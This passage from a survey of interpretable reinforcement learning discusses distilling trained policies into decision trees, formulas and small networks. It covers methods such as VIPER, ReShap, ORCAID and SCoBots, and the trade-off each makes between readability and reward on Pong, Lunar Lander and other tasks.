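which is the teacher's value in that situation minus the value of the worst available action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and the teacher's value is 0.9 while the worst action is worth 0.8. The weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst action is worth −1, the weight is 1.9, so that situation appears 19 times as often in the training data.

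VIPER's weighting makes the trees much smaller. A perfect score of 21 on Pong took 769 nodes with the weighting and 7,967 without it. A score of 20 took only 127 nodes. The input to these trees described the ball and the agent's own paddle but not the opponent, so the trees could not have used the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found.

A computer can check a decision tree that is too large for a person to read in full. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a program that searches for logical counterexamples found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. After they added one node, the program proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

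### What readability costs

Asking people how readable each policy is would be slow and expensive, so in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues use two stand-ins for human judgement. The time a computer needs to choose one action represents the effort of working through a single decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. They first convert every policy to plain Python with each calculation written out, because otherwise a large network can seem as simple as a small one.

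They distilled about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks, including simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games with lists of objects as input. The policies belonged to 15 classes: linear formulas, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of "oblique" tree (whose splits test weighted sums of several inputs) and four sizes of small neural network.

No policy class gave the best trade-off on every task. A small neural network did best on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, while a tree did best on Pong. The ranking could also depend on which of the two measures was used. Trees ran faster than networks with a similar number of parameters, because each decision uses only a fraction of the tree, but they could take up more space.

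The distilled policies nearly always matched their teachers on the simple control problems, but on the robot tasks and Atari games the average policy fell well short. None of the policies solved Seaquest, where the input has 180 numbers. On Lunar Lander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong the more complex policies did worse.

Kohler and colleagues argue for their measures by showing that these lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. Neither measure depends on what the inputs mean, though, so a short rule about "feature 13" would rate as well as a short rule about the ball.

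### Short formulas with unnamed inputs

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils a trained network into a decision tree, a linear formula or a logistic regression. The logistic regression has a separate linear formula for each action and picks the action with the highest result. The table gives each distilled model's score as a percentage of the original network's, for networks trained with DQN and PPO.

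| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The linear formulas, with 8 to 16 terms plus a constant, are the most compact of the three but perform worst. A single formula has to treat the actions as points on a scale. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a formula whose output falls midway between left and right fires the main engine.

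The trees do better, but the ones for Atari games are still hard to interpret. Their inputs are 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from the screen, and nobody has worked out what these numbers mean. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above 0.81, feature 7 was at most 1.97 and feature 11 was at most 20.08. A person can follow every step without learning whether the agent was avoiding a ghost. In Lunar Lander, where the inputs are physical quantities, a similar path through the tree shows that the agent fired its main engine because it was falling quickly.

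Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which action the Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose from given feature values. This task tests whether people can follow the branches, but not whether they know what the agent is responding to. The published diagrams show only three levels of splits, while the scores come from the full trees, so a reader sees only part of the rule used to play the game.

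Agreement with the teacher predicted performance poorly. On Lunar Lander, the tree chose the same action as the DQN network in 78% of situations and the logistic regression did so in 73%, yet the tree scored far lower than the regression. This may be partly because Qian and colleagues collect examples only from the teacher's own play, which Kohler and colleagues found less effective than also collecting them from the student's.

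### When a tree is too large to read

A decision tree with 1,024 leaves may need only about ten comparisons to reach an action, so a person can trace one decision in a minute. Understanding the agent's behaviour as a whole can still be hard, because the person would have to read all 1,024 outcomes and work out how they fit together.

Researchers have not agreed on how large a rule can be and still be readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which describes readable programs for scheduling, caps their depth at four because large programs are hard to understand. The rule in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) is clearly small enough, with one split and two outcomes after pruning. A highway agency could add its own condition, such as repairing a bridge when more than 10% of it is in the worst state.

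Ringer and Tokic start with large trees and shrink them. Their method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least visited ones and keeps the change only if the reward stays high enough. The reward check matters because a rarely used branch may prevent a crash. On a version of Lunar Lander, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 237 to 206. Intermediate trees with about 120 leaves scored only 137 to 164, but rewards varied so much between episodes that small differences mean little.

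Another way to keep a tree small is to let each split test several numbers at once. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses these combined tests, called oblique splits, and puts a small linear formula at each outcome. For Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, this gave two rules that performed as well as the original network. One applies a force of $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity.

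Fewer rules may not be easier to read, since each one now requires arithmetic. Six language models rated ORCAID's rules more interpretable than ordinary trees on most of nine tasks. But the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite found ordinary trees easier to understand than models with equations. The ordinary trees in the ORCAID comparison were mostly much larger, which may explain the difference. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave testing with people to future work.

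### What the readable rule leaves out

A SCoBot's tree makes decisions from a list of objects. In their main experiments, Delfosse and colleagues extract a nearly perfect list from the game's memory. A robot or car would need an object detector, which is normally another opaque network. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the tree will show that the car braked for a pedestrian, but not that the detector was wrong.

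They simulated a poor detector by dropping 5% of objects and shifting the others by a few pixels at random. Agents still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose actions with a neural network, so the test doesn't show how well a tree would perform with such errors.

The rule also depends on the concepts people supply. Without the relations, the tree-based agents did worse on six of nine games, while the network-based agents did noticeably worse on only one, because a network can compute distances itself. Some information, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man, doesn't fit in a list of objects. A readable comparison also doesn't explain why an action should lead to reward later. A value function estimates that reward, and a named subtask can suggest why the action leads to it.

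Readable rules usually require more preparation than attention or hierarchy. The soft-attention Atari agent learned from the screen and the score without human labels, and had a higher median score than its baselines. To use named subtasks, people must define a reward for each one or annotate demonstrations. SCoBots need a detector, a set of relations and, for the best results, a person to decide what matters in each game.

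Making the decision rule readable reduces performance only slightly on simple tasks but can reduce it a lot in robotics. The 1,024-leaf trees of Ringer and Tokic matched their teacher's reward of 355 on a simulated swimmer. On a two-legged walker they scored 1,815 against the teacher's 3,917, even before any pruning to make them readable.
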